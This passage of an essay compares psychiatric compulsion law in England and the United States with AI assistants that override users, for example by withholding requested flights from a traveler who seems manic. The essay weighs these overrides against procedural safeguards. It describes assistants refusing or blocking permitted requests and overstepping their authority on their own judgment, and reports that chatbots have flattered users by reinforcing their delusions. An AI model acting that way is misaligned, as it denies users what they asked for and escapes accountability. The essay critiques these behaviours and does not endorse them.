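The power to treat is narrower and covers only the mental disorder and its symptoms or manifestations. C, the Broadmoor patient with gangrene, was already under compulsory care when he won his case. His doctors could treat his schizophrenia without his consent, but they couldn't amputate his leg. Courts have sometimes stretched this limit. *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity* cites a 1996 case in which a judge authorized a caesarean section for a woman with schizophrenia, reasoning that a stillbirth would worsen her mental state and interrupt her psychiatric treatment. Force-feeding for anorexia also counts as psychiatric treatment, so the person who has lived with anorexia for many years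 could face it even with full capacity. The Act excludes dependence on alcohol or drugs, so it doesn't permit compulsory treatment for someone who is drinking themselves to death.

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law that December, amends the 1983 Act and tightens the grounds for detention. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *MH Bill updated Keeling Schedule* (2026), an unofficial text, shows the old and new wording together. The main change is that assessors will have to find that "serious harm may be caused" unless the patient is detained or treated, and then consider the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm. Treatment under section 3 must have a reasonable prospect of easing the disorder or stopping it from worsening. Doctors will no longer be able to use section 3 for autism or a learning disability alone.

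The minister told Parliament that an independent review had found the old criteria too vague, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill [Lords] (Third sitting) Debate* (2025). But the government left "serious harm" undefined and promised guidance instead. The new wording requires only that harm *may* occur. Assessors must consider how likely the harm is, but the Act sets no minimum, so a 5 percent chance of death might be enough to meet the criteria.

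Very little of the Mental Health Act 2025 is in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few provisions that took effect on February 18, 2026, mostly about people moved to hospital from other kinds of detention and patients discharged under conditions. Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 2025 amendments* adds two that took effect on April 6, one on care providers' human rights duties and one on reviewing how the regulator learns of children's admissions. By mid-2026, the government had announced no timetable for the rest. Camden Council in London, in its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, tells practitioners to expect no substantial changes before 2027 and to keep working under the 1983 Act.

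### Medication without consent

For the first three months, doctors may give detained patients medication for their mental disorder without consent. After that, they need either the patient's consent or the approval of an independent second-opinion doctor. Under the current rules, that doctor may approve the medication even if the patient has capacity and refuses it. The rules are stricter for electroconvulsive therapy, which doctors can't give to a patient who has capacity and refuses it, except in an emergency.

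Under the 2025 Act, except in emergencies, doctors will need a second opinion from the first day and a "compelling reason" to medicate patients who refuse with capacity or who refused in a valid advance decision. A compelling reason exists if no other appropriate treatment is available or if the patient has refused all the others too, which is a less strict test than the phrase suggests.

The reform lets capable patients choose between treatments but not refuse treatment altogether. If a patient refuses one antipsychotic because it made her gain forty pounds, but agrees to take another suitable drug, her refusal will stand. If she refuses every drug, her doctors will have a compelling reason to give her one of them. The reform still helps people who object to a particular side effect. For other patients, the period before a second opinion will fall from three months to two.

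### How many detained patients lack capacity

Since the Act doesn't ask about capacity, the psychiatrist Gareth Owen and his colleagues went and measured it. They studied 350 consecutive admissions to psychiatric wards in inner-city London. Dawson (2008), in *Mental capacity and psychiatric admission*, an editorial published alongside the study in the BMJ, reports that 86 percent of the detained patients lacked capacity to consent to treatment. So did 39 percent of the patients who came in informally, without any use of legal powers, and 60 percent of all patients together. (The 60 percent figure sometimes appears as the rate among patients who weren't detained, which is a mistake.)

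Rates of incapacity varied widely by diagnosis. NEJM Clinician gives rates of 97 percent in mania and 81 percent in schizophrenia, and Dawson notes much lower rates in depression and personality disorder. The figure for mania can't be applied directly to a user who seems manic and is deciding about a flight, because these patients were ill enough for a hospital to admit them, and the researchers usually saw them within a few days of admission. The researchers also assessed decisions about treatment, which people in a manic episode may find especially hard because they feel so well. A review of 37 studies, cited in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, found that a median of only 29 percent of psychiatric patients lacked capacity for treatment decisions.

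The researchers also used a sliding scale, so the 86 percent figure may reflect the danger patients were in as well as their state of mind.

On these figures, most people detained under a law based on risk lack capacity, although about one in seven of the detained patients had capacity. Owen's team looked closely at 12 such patients. Five had probably lacked capacity on arrival and recovered quickly. Another five had recently behaved in ways that suggested a risk of self-harm or, in one case, violence, and their intentions were unclear. The last two knew the system well and had engineered their own detention, probably to get a rest from problems at home. Direct conflict between capacity and risk was therefore uncommon, though the team may have missed some cases because the patients it couldn't interview were more likely to be refusing treatment.

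The informal patients without capacity were a larger group and easier to overlook. They were not detained, so they could not apply to a tribunal, yet more than a third showed at least some reluctance about their treatment.

### Three American cases

American courts have put constitutional limits on compulsory care. Kenneth Donaldson entered a Florida state hospital in 1957, after his father asked a court to commit him, and stayed for almost fifteen years. He had been diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia but had harmed nobody. He received little treatment, and a friend had offered to look after him. In O'Connor v. Donaldson (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a person who isn't dangerous and who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. The Court left open whether a state could confine such a person in order to treat them.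 Even so, an English doctor's decision to detain someone for the sake of their health alone would be legally doubtful in the United States.

Addington v. Texas (1979) settled how strong the evidence must be to commit someone against their will. Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him after he threatened her. His lawyers wanted the state to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, while the Texas Supreme Court thought "more likely than not" was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard in between, "clear and convincing" evidence.

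The Court weighed the two kinds of error against each other, much as the earlier H/(H+M) threshold does. It rejected "more likely than not" because it thought wrongful confinement was worse than wrongful release. But it did not require the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt," because releasing someone who badly needs treatment may harm them, whereas acquitting a guilty person does them no harm. It also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove dangerousness to that standard. The Court gave no percentages, but if "clear and convincing" means about 75 percent, a wrongful confinement counts as three times as harmful as a wrongful release. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 95 percent, the ratio is nineteen to one. English tribunals use the lower standard, the balance of probabilities, and place the burden of proof on the hospital.

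The power to confine a patient doesn't automatically include the power to medicate them. In Rivers v. Katz (1986), New York's highest court held that committed patients keep the right to refuse antipsychotic drugs. Outside an emergency, the state must prove to a judge by clear and convincing evidence that the patient lacks the capacity to decide about the drugs. The judge must then weigh the patient's best interests, the side effects and any less intrusive treatment. The decision rests on New York's constitution, so it doesn't bind other states.

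American rules vary by state and setting. According to the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Championing Autonomy* (2025), three Supreme Court cases require procedural safeguards, a constitutional justification and the absence of less intrusive alternatives before a state overrides a patient's choice. A judge need not always be involved. In one of those cases, Washington v. Harper (1990), the Court accepted a review panel of prison staff.

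Rivers lets patients with capacity refuse medication, a right England has never given them, but some are confined longer as a result. A patient who is dangerous and has capacity may have to stay in the hospital without the treatment that would let them leave. Paul Appelbaum and the psychiatrist Thomas Gutheil warned in 1979 of patients "rotting with their rights on". Longer confinement is a serious harm, but a patient with capacity can end it by accepting the drugs, whereas a patient medicated by force has no similar way to stop the treatment.

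### Safeguards and the errors they guard against

Because the grounds for detention are vague and psychiatrists make mistakes, patients depend heavily on procedural safeguards. England and Wales have a fairly full set of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | A specially trained professional, usually a social worker, applies for detention, and two doctors must support it | One person's mistake or private interest |
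| Written reasons | Under section 3, each doctor must explain why other methods won't do | Decisions made out of habit that nobody can check later |
| Notice | The hospital must tell patients why it can hold them and how to appeal | Patients not knowing that they can object |
| An advocate | Someone outside the treating team helps patients use their rights | Good objections failing because patients can't put them well |
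| Least restrictive option | Section 3 applies only if treatment is impossible without detention | More force than the problem requires |
| Time limits | Detention lapses unless someone renews it | Detention outlasting the reasons for it |
| Second opinions | An outside doctor reviews longer-term medication | Clinicians' attachment to their own plans |
| Tribunal review | A judge, a doctor and a third specialist member can discharge the patient | Professionals all repeating the same mistake |

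*Main safeguards for detained patients in England and Wales.*

These safeguards depend on one another. A right of appeal is of little use to patients who don't know they have it, and a tribunal can't test reasons that nobody wrote down. Donaldson went to court repeatedly during his confinement, for years without success, so access to a judge isn't enough if the judge simply trusts the hospital.

The 2025 Act will strengthen some of these protections. The second-opinion doctor cannot be the clinician in charge of the patient or of the treatment. When a capable patient refuses medication, that doctor must also consult two people involved in the patient's care, one a nurse and the other neither a nurse nor a doctor. Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 2025 information update* reports that patients held under section 2 will have 21 days to apply to a tribunal, up from 14, though this change has no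 start date either.

Tribunals in England have tended to end detention in roughly one in ten of the cases they hear. This rate is hard to interpret. It could be low because most detentions are justified, or because tribunal members defer to the hospital's doctors, who supply most of the evidence. It also leaves out patients who are discharged shortly before a hearing, perhaps because their doctors expect to lose. The safeguard still matters a great deal to the patients tribunals release, who would otherwise have stayed until a doctor discharged them or their detention period expired.

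The High Court held in 2021 that the doctors who recommend detention must see the patient in person, even during a pandemic. The 2025 Act will let second-opinion doctors interview patients by video or telephone where they think it appropriate, but the doctor and patient must be able to hear each other, so a typed conversation wouldn't qualify. These statutes give powers to particular professionals, relatives, police officers and courts, but not to software companies. A developer who wants an assistant to freeze a user's card will need legal authority from another source.

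### One law based on capacity

Suppose a woman has both diabetes and bipolar disorder, and has the capacity to decide about treatment for each. Her doctors must accept her refusal of insulin, even if she will die, but if she refuses lithium they may be able to detain her and medicate her anyway. Critics of risk-based law find this discriminatory, because her reasons for refusing lithium may be just as good and the consequences less serious. They make a similar complaint about danger to others. A man with schizophrenia may be detained because he might become violent, while a violent husband with no mental disorder generally stays free until there is evidence of an offense, however likely he is to attack his wife again.

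In 2006 John Dawson, a New Zealand law professor, and George Szmukler, a psychiatrist in London, proposed replacing mental health and capacity law with a single statute for all treatment without consent, whether for a psychosis or a broken hip. Doctors could use it only if the patient lacked capacity and the treatment was in the patient's best interests. Capacity law does more to protect patients' choices, but mental health law has stronger rules on detention, force and emergencies. The new statute would combine these strengths. The criminal law would deal with people who were dangerous but had capacity, as it does with everyone else.

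Northern Ireland adopted this approach in the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016, after an official review called for a single framework. The Act covers people aged 16 and over and requires more safeguards for more serious interventions. But it has come into force only in stages. Its rules on depriving people of their liberty took effect in 2019, while the 1986 mental health legislation stayed in use. Northern Ireland therefore doesn't yet show how psychiatry works when compulsion is allowed only for people who lack capacity.

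Dawson himself described one difficulty in his 2008 editorial. Many patients regain capacity soon after treatment begins, and doctors applying a capacity test strictly would have to release them each time, perhaps before the treatment had done any lasting good. It seems right that someone who regains capacity after a single episode should decide whether to continue treatment. That is less comforting to the family of someone who recovers, stops the medication and relapses every spring, although such a person could state while well what should happen next time.

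Suicidal people who have capacity are a harder case for the proposal. Many patients with depression or personality disorder in Owen's study kept their capacity, and a capacity-based law would give doctors no power to hold them once that was clear. In practice, doctors would probably hold them anyway and report that they lacked capacity. That might save lives, but doctors would still be detaining people because of risk, and a tribunal would find this harder to see behind a capacity assessment. Under the present Act, doctors can at least detain some people openly because they are in danger.

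A capacity-based law is still fairer than the present one for most patients, because it applies the same test to every illness.

### The claim that nobody should decide for another

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, raises a more radical objection. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that others must recognize, and is distinct from mental capacity, the ability that assessors test. *From Substitute to Supported Decision Making* reports that 182 states and regional organizations had ratified the Convention. It also describes three grounds on which psychiatry has taken decisions away from patients: their diagnosis, the likely results of their choices, and poor decision-making skills.

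The UN committee that monitors the Convention rejected all three in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* explains that, in the committee's view, real or perceived deficits in mental capacity never justify denying someone legal capacity. The committee therefore says states should abolish substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another, and the forced treatment it allows. It objects to capacity tests partly because assessors use them mainly on disabled people, and partly because the tests presume that an outsider can accurately judge how someone's mind works. Its standard would rule out both Dawson and Szmukler's single statute and the laws that statute was meant to replace.

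The committee wants supported decision-making to replace substitute decision-making. A supporter might explain the options, help the person communicate, or go with them to appointments, but the person decides. If nobody can establish what the person wants, even after serious efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of judging what would be good for them.

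The UN human rights office takes a similarly strict view of detention. Under Article 14, disability may never justify a deprivation of liberty. *Mental health law and the UN Convention* quotes the office's argument that the drafters rejected proposals to forbid only detention based "solely" on disability. The office concludes that it is discriminatory to detain someone for a mental disorder combined with dangerousness. These grounds closely match those in the Mental Health Act.

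Some of the committee's best evidence is historical. *An end to coercion* cites cases in which substitute decision-making led to the physical and sexual abuse of patients, and governments used psychiatry to suppress political dissent. Safeguards on paper didn't protect those people. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, adds that critics often focus on the problems with the committee's model and forget the considerable failings of the older laws.

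Many clinicians and lawyers think the committee has gone too far. Szmukler, who shares its concern about discrimination, calls its position "absolutist" and at odds with centuries of law, according to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*. Dawson argues there that the Convention's rights are ambiguous and sometimes inconsistent. For example, a state that never treats anyone against their will may fail to protect a patient's health or life. Others question whether people with mental health conditions always have decision-making capacity. Mahomed, Stein and Patel (2018) describe this factual dispute in *Involuntary mental health treatment in the era of the United Nations Convention*, though they favor moving toward recognizing that capacity.

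Some reformers want to reduce coercion without waiting for that dispute to end. *Reframing involuntary treatment as a sentinel event*, published in January 2026, borrows the hospital term for grave incidents that call for an investigation, such as surgery on the wrong limb. Treating each use of force this way would make staff look for what they could have done earlier, even if they eventually had no other choice.

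### The hardest cases

The committee's position is hardest to defend when a person's present wishes conflict with everything else they are known to want. For example, a patient may refuse insulin because a voice has told her it is poison. Supporters can sit with her, explain, and bring her sister, but she may still refuse. If they respect the refusal, she dies because of a false belief. If they give her the insulin because she has always wanted to live, they follow the best interpretation of her will but inject her over her objection. It is hard to see how that differs from substitute decision-making, except in name.

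Defenders of compulsory care also face a hard case. A man with schizophrenia has taken antipsychotics for ten years. He knows that he relapses without them, but on them he sleeps fourteen hours a day and can't read a novel, and he would rather have four clear months and a bad one. He has capacity and threatens nobody. Under the 1983 Act, his doctors may still be able to detain him when his health begins to suffer and medicate him for months without asking anyone outside the hospital, whereas a cancer patient with capacity could refuse treatment for the same reasons.

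The second case is a good reason to give capacity much more weight than English law does now. The first suggests that no law can completely avoid making decisions on a patient's behalf, and that it is safer to openly call them substitute decisions. Hospitals owe patients reasons, a second opinion and a hearing when they override a refusal. A doctor who claims only to be interpreting the patient's will could more easily argue that there is no override to review. An AI assistant could make the same argument if it withheld a flight because it had inferred what the traveler really wanted.

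## Who may decide, and by what procedure

When an assistant withholds requested flights to Iceland from a sleepless traveler who talks of universal truths, it acts on three decisions. Someone decided that this combination is a sign of disorder, someone or some software decided that this traveler is impaired tonight, and someone decided that the right response to impairment is to withhold the flights rather than list them with a comment. In English psychiatry, different people mostly make these decisions. The profession writes the diagnostic criteria, clinicians assess the patient, and Parliament sets out what they may do next. With an assistant, one company usually writes the list of signs, trains the model to look for them and chooses the response.

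Separating the decisions lets the traveler accept some and dispute others. They might agree that mania is an illness, deny that they have it, and add that even a manic person should be allowed to look up the price of a flight. Several parties could claim the right to answer these objections.

| Who decides | What they know | Who holds them to account | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Their own life and values, though perhaps not their own impairment | They live with the result | They want the request granted |
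| Someone they chose | How the person usually behaves | The person, who can choose someone else | Money, exhaustion or a wish for control |
| A clinician | Illness in general, and this patient after an examination | Licensing boards and courts | Fear of blame if the patient dies |
| A court | Whatever evidence the parties bring | Higher courts | Habitual trust in doctors |
| A legislature | Patterns across the population | Voters | Hostility to unpopular minorities |
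| The company | Millions of conversations, but little about life outside them | Customers, courts and regulators | Revenue from use, and fear of lawsuits |
| The model | Everything the person has typed, within seconds | Nobody directly, so the company must answer for it | Training that rewards pleasing users or protecting the company |

*Rival claims to decide.*

### What counts as a disorder

Clinicians have a mixed record of deciding what counts as a disorder, though they seem the natural people to do it. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, announced that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. He blamed masters who were too familiar with enslaved people or too cruel to them, and he recommended whipping anyone who seemed sulky and likely to run. Some Northern doctors ridiculed the idea, and it is unclear how many Southern doctors used it.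 But slaveholders, who paid for the medical care of the people they enslaved, would welcome the diagnosis, and the patients couldn't object to it.

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973. Psychiatrists who defended the listing mostly knew gay people as patients in distress. For a study published in 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker recruited 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who weren't in therapy, and experts who read their personality tests couldn't tell which men were gay. Activists disrupted the Association's meetings from 1970 and later argued their case on its panels. The board then replaced the diagnosis with a narrower one for people troubled by their orientation, and in 1974 about 58 percent of the members who voted upheld the change.

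Defining a disorder is partly a choice about where to draw a line, so voting on it doesn't make diagnosis merely political, though people sometimes cite that vote as proof that it is. Astronomers voted on the definition of a planet too. It is more worrying that experts who saw a skewed sample of patients kept the diagnosis for sixteen years after Hooker published her results. An AI company that learns about its users mainly from complaints and disasters also sees a skewed sample.

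In the Soviet Union, the psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his colleagues broadened the diagnosis of schizophrenia to include a "sluggish" form, whose very faint symptoms could include wanting to reform society. In 1969 psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, and found him sane. A commission in Moscow reversed the finding, and the authorities confined him until 1974. A young psychiatrist, Semyon Gluzman, helped write an independent report that agreed with the Tashkent doctors. A court sent Gluzman to a labor camp for seven years, officially for anti-Soviet agitation. American psychiatrists who examined Grigorenko in 1979 found no mental illness.

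The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz thought all psychiatric coercion was abuse of this kind. In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961), he argued that a disease is something wrong with the body, so a mind can be "sick" only metaphorically. He thought that what psychiatrists call symptoms were problems in living or breaches of social rules. Szasz did not object to adults paying for therapy, but he wanted to abolish involuntary commitment and the insanity defense. Criminal courts would then deal with people who harm others, and nobody would interfere with people who harm only themselves.

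The usual reply is that misuse is a reason to improve the procedure, not to abandon the concept. Critics accused the Soviet psychiatrists of calling healthy people ill, an accusation that makes most sense if some people really are ill. The patient who thinks her insulin is poison has lost something that Grigorenko hadn't, even if no one can find a lesion in her brain.

This reply works well for Grigorenko, who needed an independent doctor and a judge willing to overrule the state. It does much less for the enslaved people Cartwright had in mind, because he defined running away as a symptom of a disease, drapetomania. A careful hearing in Louisiana, with a second opinion and a right of appeal, would have confirmed the diagnosis for a man who had run away several times. Procedures for individual cases can't correct a bad definition, so there must be a separate procedure for reviewing definitions.

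AI companies are already writing their own definitions of what is unhealthy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" on ChatGPT as one aim, though the standard diagnostic manuals don't list such a condition. The idea may be a good one, but OpenAI has a financial interest in how the condition is defined, since heavy use brings in revenue and can lead to lawsuits when users are harmed. A company should use established definitions where it can. It should publish any new one, with the evidence, before training a model on it, and seek comments from people who have had the condition and from people the definition might wrongly include. Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, favor "many legitimate centers of oversight" over a single one, and definitions seem a good place to start.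 If a model invents a new kind of disorder during a conversation, none of these centers can review the definition before it is used.

### Whether this person is impaired now

Judging a person's case can require facts that the person has told only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know she was suicidal. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which took the role of a therapist called Harry, and the log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. The chatbot recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk.

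Her case suggests that a model should detect possible problems and a trained person should judge them. It doesn't show that a model, or a stranger reading the log, could have assessed her capacity. The user should have a chance to respond before anyone else is involved, because a single answer can often clear up a suspicion.

A friend or relative may know what is normal for the user, but the user must choose that person. For example, a husband might tell the household's shared assistant that his wife is unstable and mustn't book trips alone. He may be worried about her or stopping her from leaving him, and the assistant can't tell which.

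In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose that a model assess the situation in a conversation, such as a user repeatedly seeking confirmation of a suspicion, without classifying the user. This is a narrower question, which a model can answer more reliably. They argue that a label such as "vulnerable" licenses paternalism because it seems to justify overriding the user's own account of what they need. Their approach suits comments and questions to the user, but it can't support a phone call to a relative, because making that call involves a claim about the person.

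### What may be done about it

Even a correct finding that someone is ill doesn't settle whether others may override their preferences. C, the Broadmoor patient, had schizophrenia and was still allowed to refuse the amputation of his leg. Clinicians know more than most people about illness, but they have no special authority on how much liberty to give up for safety. In a democracy, legislatures should mainly decide that, and courts should protect people whom the majority dislikes.

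A company doesn't need permission to have its assistant comment on a request, and it has wide freedom to have the assistant decline one. It should have authority from a law or from the customer to freeze a customer's card. The assistant can carry out the rule it was given, but it shouldn't decide mid-conversation that a case is serious enough to justify a stronger step.

### How OpenAI handles sensitive conversations

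OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a slower "reasoning" model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

By the end of the month, users had noticed that ChatGPT was switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches message by message and only temporarily, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that Turley was describing any sensitive or emotional topic, which covers much more than acute distress. According to *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025), paying customers complained that OpenAI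 was moving them to other models without their consent.

These customers had chosen a model, so the switch overrode a stated preference, though only for one message at a time. Their complaint about secrecy was fair, because users who can learn of a switch only by asking must already suspect it, and OpenAI could easily have put a short label on the reply. Still, routing by topic is gentler than routing by distress in one respect, because it implies nothing about the user's state of mind. A widow who mentions her husband's funeral gets the more careful model because of the subject, not because anyone has judged her unwell. The following month, OpenAI changed where some of these messages went. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), users who had picked a non-reasoning model would get GPT-5 Instant, for speed.

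Clinicians advise OpenAI on these systems. In September 2025 it had a council on well-being and a separate network of more than 250 physicians, over 90 of whom had contributed to its research on mental health. By October, it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's responses. Such advisers can improve definitions and general rules, but they don't examine users, and the company chooses them and may disregard their advice. OpenAI acknowledged this when it introduced the council, writing that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

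OpenAI's policy on contacting the police is mainly meant to protect people other than the user, so it isn't paternalistic in itself. In August 2025 the company said that human reviewers might refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger that followed.

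Eight months later, the complaint was that OpenAI had reported too little. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* covers chief executive Sam Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting had occurred. OpenAI had banned an account the previous June without alerting the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for reviewing conversations. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the most serious cases are investigated further, with mental health experts helping on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. A therapist in California has a duty to protect others only when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so OpenAI may report people whom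 a therapist wouldn't have to report.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. As evidence that referrals work, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, investigators couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

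### Laws and lawsuits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish its details and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law on suicidal users, and Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

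California's law requires a comment but never an override. It doesn't cover mania or delusions, so it wouldn't affect the Iceland reply. The annual referral figures will also be hard to interpret. If a company showed the crisis line to everyone who typed "I'm dead", it would report a very large number of referrals, and nobody could tell how many of those users needed one.

A later California bill, AB 1988, would go further. As introduced in February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026), it required a chatbot to stop responding for 20 minutes if a crisis continued or got worse, and barred it from diagnosing the user or describing the pause as a punishment. Under the amended version, summarized in the California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026), anyone who said several times within 72 hours that they intended to harm themselves or others would have their account suspended until a human reviewed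 it. The bill had reached the state Senate by late May.

The 20-minute pause ends at a known time, whereas a suspension lasts until a reviewer reaches the case. The effect of either on someone like Rottenberg is hard to predict. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, and a pause might have changed that. But losing her only confidant could also have left Rottenberg more alone on a very bad night.

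On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. The states also accuse the company of misleading the public about these risks, and ask courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that policy should apply to the entire industry.

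OpenAI could fix much of what the states complain about without overriding anyone, because a chatbot that stops telling users their delusions are true has only stopped agreeing with them. But the suits also give OpenAI a reason to override more often. Under the earlier H/(H+M) threshold, a missed case can lead to a lawsuit, while a false alarm may lose the company a subscription at most. A company that counted only its own losses would act on too little evidence, so it shouldn't be the only judge of how sure its assistant must be before overriding someone.

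### Safeguards for an assistant

Most of the protections that patients have against compulsory care have an equivalent that is easy to implement in software. These protections need to be stronger when an assistant's intervention is more intrusive.

| Safeguard | Declining or delaying one request | Pausing an account or a payment | Telling someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In the same reply | At once | Beforehand, unless a warning would add to the danger |
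| Reason | One sentence about what the user wrote | The messages that led to the pause | Full written reasons |
| Way to contest | A question the user can answer | A quick appeal to a person | Review by someone outside the company |
| Time limit | That request only | A fixed period, after which the pause lapses | A date for deleting the file |
| Record | An anonymous count | A log the user can read | Both sides of the conversation |
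| Human review | Of a random sample, afterwards | Before any extension | Before anyone is told |

*Suggested safeguards, by intrusiveness of the step.*

For a single request, an assistant can apply the first three safeguards in two sentences: "You've mentioned two nights without sleep, so I haven't searched for flights yet. Shall I go ahead?" If the user says yes, an assistant that can only search should run the search.

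A mistaken judgment about a person's mind is harder to contest than most other mistakes. ChatGPT estimates users' ages, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through an outside company (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), but no document proves that a person's judgment is sound. The assistant therefore has to ask something the user can answer, and it must not count an objection as another symptom. Psychiatrists sometimes treat denial of illness as a sign of it, and are sometimes right, but an assistant that did so would leave a healthy user no way to correct the mistake.

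OpenAI's message-by-message routing handles duration well, because each switch lapses almost immediately. Xu and colleagues argue that an assessment tied to a situation should expire with the situation. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes efforts to recognize risk that emerges over time, and a system can't do that if it retains nothing. A workable compromise would be to keep recent evidence and discard the conclusion. If the traveler mentioned on Tuesday that they weren't sleeping, the assistant could take that into account on Wednesday, but it shouldn't store the note "user is manic".

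Only complete records protect users, as the Brazilian case shows. But a record of suspected mental illness can also leak or turn up in a custody dispute. An anonymous count is enough for declined requests.

At OpenAI, trained staff review a case before the company contacts the police or, in cases of acute distress, a teenager's parents. But an alert may not go out when it should, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such a failure. Staffing is also a limit. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up.

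Whether human review is realistic depends on the number of cases. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 560,000 weekly users who may show signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI would need almost 1,200 full-time reviewers. Police referrals, at a little over 200 a quarter, come to about three per working day, so an outside panel could read every one. For mild steps, the panel could check a random sample of 1,000 cases, which would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken overrides to within about three percentage points, even if there were millions of cases.

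### Where the comparison with psychiatry fails

An assistant should describe what it has read and not diagnose the user, because it hasn't examined them. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office, and 1,189 of them said he wasn't. Goldwater sued for libel and won. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined. The same reasoning applies to an assistant, even though it often has much more private material than those psychiatrists had.

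An AI system also has no treating relationship with the user. A psychiatrist who overrides a patient usually has to see them again the next morning and deal with the consequences. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz warns of a "mirage of mind", in which fluent replies give users a sense of a therapeutic relationship that the system can't support. A user may therefore accept an override from an assistant as they would from a doctor who knows them, which makes it more important to tell the user how little the assistant knows about them.

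Since an assistant can't lock anyone up, most of its overrides need far less procedure than psychiatric detention does. But the definitions and general rules behind those overrides usually need more scrutiny than psychiatry's, because a company with an odd idea of mania applies it to hundreds of millions of people at once, while a psychiatrist with the same idea harms the patients on one ward.

Unlike detained patients, most users can also leave. Xu and colleagues argue that people who meet blanket restrictions on one platform move to less regulated models, where the risk may be higher and nobody can see it. That gives a company a practical reason to explain its refusals courteously.

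### Emergencies

This procedure may seem too slow when someone's life is in danger. Mill's officer had no time to warn the man at the bridge or to write down his reasons.

The best-documented cases developed over months. Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT for months, the Brazilian farmer's alleged messages covered two months, and OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account months before the shooting. In each case, a trained person would have had time to read the conversation, ask for a second opinion and record a reason. Acting faster would have helped only if someone had also made a better decision.

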